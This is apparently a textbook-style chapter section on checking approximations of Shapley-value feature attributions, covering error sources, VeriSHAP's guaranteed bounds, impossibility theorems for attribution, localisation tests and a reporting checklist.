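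## Checking an approximation, and what accuracy does not guarantee

A computed attribution can differ from the number the reader wants for four reasons. The software may use a value function that doesn't fit the reader's question. It may replace the background distribution with a small sample. The method may converge to something other than the Shapley value. Finally, using a finite number of draws adds random error. Analysts usually check an attribution by repeating the calculation, which detects only the random error.

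### Four errors in one attribution

Suppose two binary features are always equal in the data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally likely. The model is $f = x_1^2x_2 + x_1$ and the input is (1, 1). An analyst wants conditional Shapley values but runs GradientSHAP with 200 draws and a background of ten rows, six of which happen to be (0, 0). The table traces the attribution of feature 1 from its conditional Shapley value to the GradientSHAP estimate.

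| Quantity | Feature 1 | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.50 | | |
| Marginal Shapley value, full background | 0.75 | +0.25 | Value function |
| Marginal Shapley value, ten rows | 0.90 | +0.15 | Background sample |
| Expected gradients, ten rows | 1.00 | +0.10 | Bias of the method |
| GradientSHAP, one run | 0.94 | −0.06 | Sampling variance |

The standard error after 200 draws is about 0.07, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 1.07. This interval excludes both the conditional value and the marginal value for the full background. More draws would only narrow the interval around 1.00.

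We can check how much the choice of value function matters by computing the attributions again with a different one. If they barely change, the choice is unimportant for this prediction. If they change a lot, no statistical test can determine which is right, because that depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model's code or about the information in the data.

Testing for error from the background sample requires new reference rows, because changing the random seed while keeping the same rows does not reveal it. In the example, a sample of ten rows gives feature 1's marginal value a typical error of 0.24, more than three times the standard error from the draws. Exact algorithms have this error too. For a linear model with a coefficient of 2 on a feature whose standard deviation is 3, a background of 100 rows gives the feature's exact marginal value a standard error of 2 × 3/√100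 = 0.6.

Detecting a method's bias requires a comparison with exact values or an unbiased estimate. An analyst can make this comparison for a few features even when an unbiased estimate for every feature would take too much computation. With permutation sampling, 10,000 evaluations provide 5,000 contributions for a single feature, however many features the model has. The check should use the same background rows as the original run, since otherwise the difference could come from the background.

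### Sums, repeated runs and rankings

A correct sum is weak evidence because it is only one condition on $d$ numbers. Dividing the total equally among the features satisfies it. Permutation sampling satisfies it after one ordering, and FastSHAP's correction enforces it. GradientSHAP's result for the maximum function showed that the shares can be wrong even when the sum is correct and does not vary between draws. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe a completeness check as trivial for methods that have completeness as an axiom.

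Repeated runs show how much an estimate varies around the value it converges to, but not whether that value is correct. Path-dependent TreeSHAP and a trained FastSHAP explainer return the same answer every time, so repeating them reveals none of their error. Confidence intervals have the same limitation, and they also need to be wider when there are many features. If we compute a 95% interval for each of 50,176 pixels, we should expect about 2,500 intervals to miss the value they are meant to cover. To cover all the pixels at once with 95% confidence, the intervals must extend about 4.9 standard errors to each side instead of 2.

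Many readers look only at which features come first, so an analyst may want to check how stable the ranking is. One way is to compare two runs with different seeds, using their rank correlation or the number of top 20 features they share. To check the order of two features, we need the standard error of the difference between them. If their errors are independent and their standard errors are equal, this is $\sqrt2$ times the standard error of each. GradientSHAP uses the same draws for every feature, so the errors usually aren't independent, and it is better to calculate the difference for each draw and estimate the standard error from the spread of those differences. A biased method can return the same wrong order on every run, so a stable ranking doesn't rule out bias.

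Comparing two methods can reveal a bias, but only if both are meant to estimate the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Before treating such a disagreement as real, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, comparing their value functions and baselines, and measuring each method's approximation error against a run with more samples.

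### Guaranteed bounds for neural networks

Bias is hardest to check in neural networks, because exact values are rarely available for comparison. VeriSHAP, a 2026 algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, computes exact values for some networks with too many coalitions to enumerate, and guaranteed bounds for others.

To find feature $i$'s Shapley value, the algorithm starts with all coalitions of the other features in one set, called a *branch*. It calculates lower and upper bounds on $i$'s marginal contribution that hold for every coalition in the branch. It then chooses another feature and splits the branch into the coalitions that contain this feature and those that don't, since smaller branches allow tighter bounds.

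If a branch requires $r$ features to be present and $a$ to be absent, its weight is

$$\Lambda=\frac{r!\,a!}{(r+a+1)!},$$

the probability that feature $i$ arrives after all $r$ and before all $a$ in a random order. The weighted sum of the lower bounds is a lower bound on the Shapley value, and the weighted sum of the upper bounds is an upper bound.

The bounds for each branch come from neural network verification, a field that develops ways to prove properties of a network for a whole range of inputs. VeriSHAP lets each undecided feature be present to any degree between 0 and 1 and works out, layer by layer, the range of outputs this allows.

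For the unit $\max(0,\,x_1+3x_2+x_3-3)$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the output before any split lies between 0 and 2 with feature 1 present and between 0 and 1 with it absent. Feature 1's contribution, and therefore its Shapley value, must be between −1 and 2. Splitting on feature 2 gives two cases. If feature 2 is absent, the output is 0 whatever the values of the other features, so feature 1 contributes 0. If feature 2 is present, the output is $x_1+x_3$, so feature 1 contributes 1. Each case has weight 1/2, so the Shapley value is exactly 1/2, and there is no need to split on feature 3.

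In the second branch, where feature 2 is present, simple ranges are not enough. The output is between 1 and 2 with feature 1 and between 0 and 1 without it, so the ranges only show that feature 1's contribution is between 0 and 2. VeriSHAP uses bounds that are linear functions of the features. These bounds account for feature 3 having the same state in both cases, so its effect cancels.

If there were 98 features like $x_3$ instead of one, and both 3s in the formula were changed to 99, the same two branches would replace $2^{99}$ coalitions. In the worst case, though, the algorithm has to keep splitting until every branch contains a single coalition, so its running time can still grow exponentially in the number of features.

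Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a zero baseline and dividing the image into 64 squares. This gives $2^{64}$ coalitions, about $1.8\times10^{19}$, but the algorithm found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, and its bounds showed the main pattern after 25. This worked because the network's output was constant across many coalitions.

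They also explained networks trained on tabular datasets, using marginal values with 100 background rows. The table gives median times for three of these datasets on one graphics processor. A dash means the algorithm ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

| Dataset | Features | Bounds within ±10% of the output | Within ±1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
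| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | – | – |

The SHAP package's exact algorithm was faster than VeriSHAP on smaller problems, but it ran out of memory above about a million coalitions, or 20 features. Difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of features, since VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features. It also depends on the type of network. On a mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with the smooth activation function tanh.

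If 60 features share the output, the average attribution is less than 2% of it, so the ±10% bounds may not show whether a typical attribution is positive or negative. They can still identify a few dominant features.

Because VeriSHAP provides exact values, researchers can also use it to test estimators on networks too large for enumeration. Boetius and colleagues did this on three datasets, with the average input as the baseline and 100 runs per method. Leverage SHAP had a lower mean squared error than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on tree ensembles. The errors of TreeMSR, the version of RegressionMSR with a tree surrogate, varied greatly from one dataset to another. Its good results on tree ensembles may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on neural networks.

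Boetius and colleagues also argue that running VeriSHAP can be faster than measuring an estimator's variance. On the mushroom data, 100 runs of KernelSHAP at the largest feasible sample size took 346 seconds. But ten runs would give a rough idea of the variance in a tenth of the time, and formulas can give KernelSHAP's standard errors without repeated runs. VeriSHAP has a clearer advantage when the user needs a guarantee, because no number of repeated runs can provide one. Its bounds apply only to the value function and background rows that the user supplies.

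### A budget for one photograph

VeriSHAP's digit example had 64 features, while a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. The table shows what different methods would require for one such photograph at 10,000 model evaluations a second. The sampling and regression methods use a single baseline.

| Method | Model runs | Time | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, 200 draws | 200 forward and 200 backward passes | About 0.1 seconds | None |
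| One random ordering | 50,177 evaluations | 5 seconds | None |
| 100 random orderings | About 5 million evaluations | 8 minutes | None |
| Linear regression, 100 coalitions per pixel | About 5 million evaluations | 8 minutes | A 20 GB matrix and about 3.5 hours for the fit |

One ordering gives each pixel a single sampled contribution, so its error can't be estimated. Even a hundred orderings may be far too few for individual pixels. The earlier model outputs 1 only when at least half its features are present, so each ordering gives all the credit to one pixel. After 100 orderings, at least 50,076 pixels have an attribution of zero and the rest have 0.01 or more, although every pixel's Shapley value is about 0.00002.

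Totals over regions are much more accurate. In the same example, a region with a quarter of the pixels should get 0.25 in total, and sampling 100 orderings gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.04. A region's total is the sum of its pixels' Shapley values, and this sum can differ from the Shapley value of the region treated as one feature.

Regression estimates of Shapley values have random error. Musco and Witter measured errors of roughly 3% to 10% in their tests of Leverage SHAP, but the models they tested were tree ensembles with at most 101 features, so those figures are a poor guide to the size of the error for a photograph.

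GradientSHAP estimates have random error from sampling and a bias, which is the difference between expected gradients and Shapley values. More draws reduce the random error, and even 20,000 would take only about ten seconds. We can check for the bias by comparing totals over regions with those from permutation sampling, using the same background for both. Suppose GradientSHAP gives a region 0.40 with a standard error of 0.01, while 100 orderings give 0.25 with a standard error of 0.04. The gap of 0.15 is more than three times its own standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. This check takes about 5,000 times as long as the explanation, so it makes sense to run it on a few typical images instead of every prediction.

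### What even exact attributions cannot show

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital may want to know whether its model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions can be useless for such questions, even without any estimation error. Their main theorem has these premises:

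1. The attributions are complete.
2. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model.
3. The question concerns a limited range of the feature's values around the input, and some of the background lies outside that range.
4. The possible models include ones that behave in any specified way inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks can do this.
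5. The user sees only the attribution for this input and needs a rule that works for every possible model.

Suppose a user relies on a rule based on the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. For each kind, the rule has a lowest probability of being correct across all models of that kind. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin toss also gives a total of 1, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

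Expected gradients, which GradientSHAP converges to, and marginal Shapley values both satisfy the first two premises. Conditional Shapley values can violate the second premise when features are correlated, because a feature that the model ignores can still get credit.

The proof relies on the model being able to take any values outside the range. When a model is additive, the first two premises make a feature's attribution equal to the value of that feature's function at the input minus the function's average over the background. Changing the function far from the input changes this average, and can therefore produce any attribution without affecting the model's behavior near the input.

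For example, take a model with one feature, an input of 0 and a background in which half the values are −3 and half are 3. Between −1 and 1, model A outputs $x$ and model B outputs $-x$. Outside this range, both follow straight lines to an output of −1 at −3 and at 3. Each model outputs 0 at the input and −1 on average over the background, so the feature's exact Shapley value is 1 in both. Yet a small increase in the feature from 0 raises A's output and lowers B's.

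The plain gradient distinguishes A from B, because it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can always detect whether a differentiable model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. This guarantee does not cover larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also considered average performance over simple models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x=1$ the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. This rate depends on the background more than their stated condition suggests. With $n=2$ and a background with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the signs differ for 31% of models. If every baseline is instead about 0.87, the mean square is still 0.75, which satisfies their condition, but the signs differ for only about 1%.

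Their experiments tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. They used five tabular and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each, and explained 20 test inputs per network. They changed each tested feature's value by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

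SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence about accurate Shapley values, because the researchers used a version of SHAP that hides groups of pixels together. They also didn't test GradientSHAP, and they ran integrated gradients with single baselines.

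One reply to the theorem is that its standard is too strict, since a rule that fails on specially constructed models might work on models produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of real data or the training algorithm could help, but they found little sign of this in their experiments.

A user can also compare attributions for several inputs. When the feature in the example increases from 0 to 0.5, its attribution rises from 1 to 1.5 in model A and falls from 1 to 0.5 in model B, which shows the direction of the feature's effect. However, running the model on both inputs gives the same information without attributions.

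A third reply is that the theorem applies attributions to a question they weren't designed to answer. Sarpong and Commey make this argument about failures of attribution methods in general. A Shapley value divides the difference between a prediction and a reference output, and the theorem doesn't show that it does this badly. A risk manager who wants to divide the difference between two forecasts among their inputs needs exactly such a division, and a closer approximation is then more useful. But for someone asking what a higher income would do, greater accuracy doesn't help. (Sarpong and Commey also describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can have certain desirable properties together, but it restricts what users can infer from attributions, not which attributions can exist.)

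Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs to find out how changes in features affect its output. They give a formula for the number of random tests needed if the output can't change faster than a known rate. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of a feature, and we want to detect an output change of at least 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Five evaluations then give a 92% chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a 90% chance of detection takes about 20,000 evaluations.

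### Localisation tests

Researchers often evaluate explanations of images by *localisation*, which measures how well the highlighted pixels match a region that people have marked. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applied this test to GradientSHAP and four other methods. It used 11 image classifiers with 7 million to 303 million parameters, and three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays of collapsed lungs.

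One of their scores is the fraction of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that fall inside a marked region of $K$ pixels. A random ranking's average score would equal the region's share of the image. The table compares that share with the range of scores across the 11 models. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer.

| Dataset | Average share of the image marked | GradientSHAP | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
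|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 0.181 | 0.198–0.233 | 0.247–0.296 | 0.195–0.349 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.325–0.356 | 0.320–0.367 | 0.313–0.458 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.016–0.031 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.009–0.024 |

GradientSHAP therefore did only slightly better than a random ranking. Integrated gradients scored within 0.004 of it for every model and dataset. On a second score, which also uses the signs of the attributions, GradientSHAP got between 0.495 and 0.503, where 0.5 is expected by chance. Yet most of the classifiers were almost perfect on the COVID and pet images.

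Larger models didn't produce better-localised explanations. The largest model scored significantly higher than the others in 11 of 90 comparisons between models of different sizes within the same family. A smaller model matched or beat it in another 31, and the remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small.

A low localisation score can have several causes. The model may rely on something outside the marked region, such as a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and an accurate explanation would then highlight the label. The model may also use only part of the region, such as a pet's face. Or the attributions may be noisy or biased. The score alone doesn't show which cause applies, because it is calculated without comparing the attributions with the model's behaviour or with Shapley values.

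A high localisation score can also be misleading. Pets tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a method that always highlighted the middle would score fairly well without using the model. Sarpong and Commey object that judging a method by localisation confuses *plausibility* (agreement with human judgement) with *faithfulness* (agreement with what the model does).

The scaling study also checked whether the explanations depend on what the models had learned. When the researchers replaced the weights of ten layers with random values, the maps from all five methods changed moderately or strongly. Sarpong and Commey consider such a check necessary but insufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still give features the wrong credit.

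A more informative test is to train a model on data with a deliberate shortcut, such as a word that always appears in positive reviews, confirm that the model uses the shortcut, and then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Sarpong and Commey favour this approach because researchers then know a feature that the model itself uses. But the test mainly checks the ranking, so it can't confirm that the size of the attribution is right.

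### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Adapted to approximations of Shapley values, a report should state:

- the model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or its log odds
- what counts as a feature, and any grouping, smoothing or use of absolute values before display
- the value function, and the number and source of the reference inputs
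- the quantity to which the method converges, with the software version and any settings that change this quantity, such as added noise
- the number of draws or coalitions, the random seed, and standard errors for the attributions under discussion
- the gap in the sum, and how much the attributions change with a new background sample
- the result of any comparison with exact or unbiased values
- the results of a check that the attributions depend on the model's learned weights
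- the question that the attributions are meant to answer, and evidence that they can answer it.

Most of this fits into a short note. For GradientSHAP on a photograph, the note might read: "We estimated expected gradients for the log odds of 'dog', using 2,000 draws from 500 random training photographs and no added noise. We report totals for 16 regions, with standard errors below 0.02. Using a second background sample changed the totals by at most 0.03. The totals differed by up to 0.08 from the regional sums of pixel Shapley values, which we estimated from 100 random orderings with standard errors of about 0.04."
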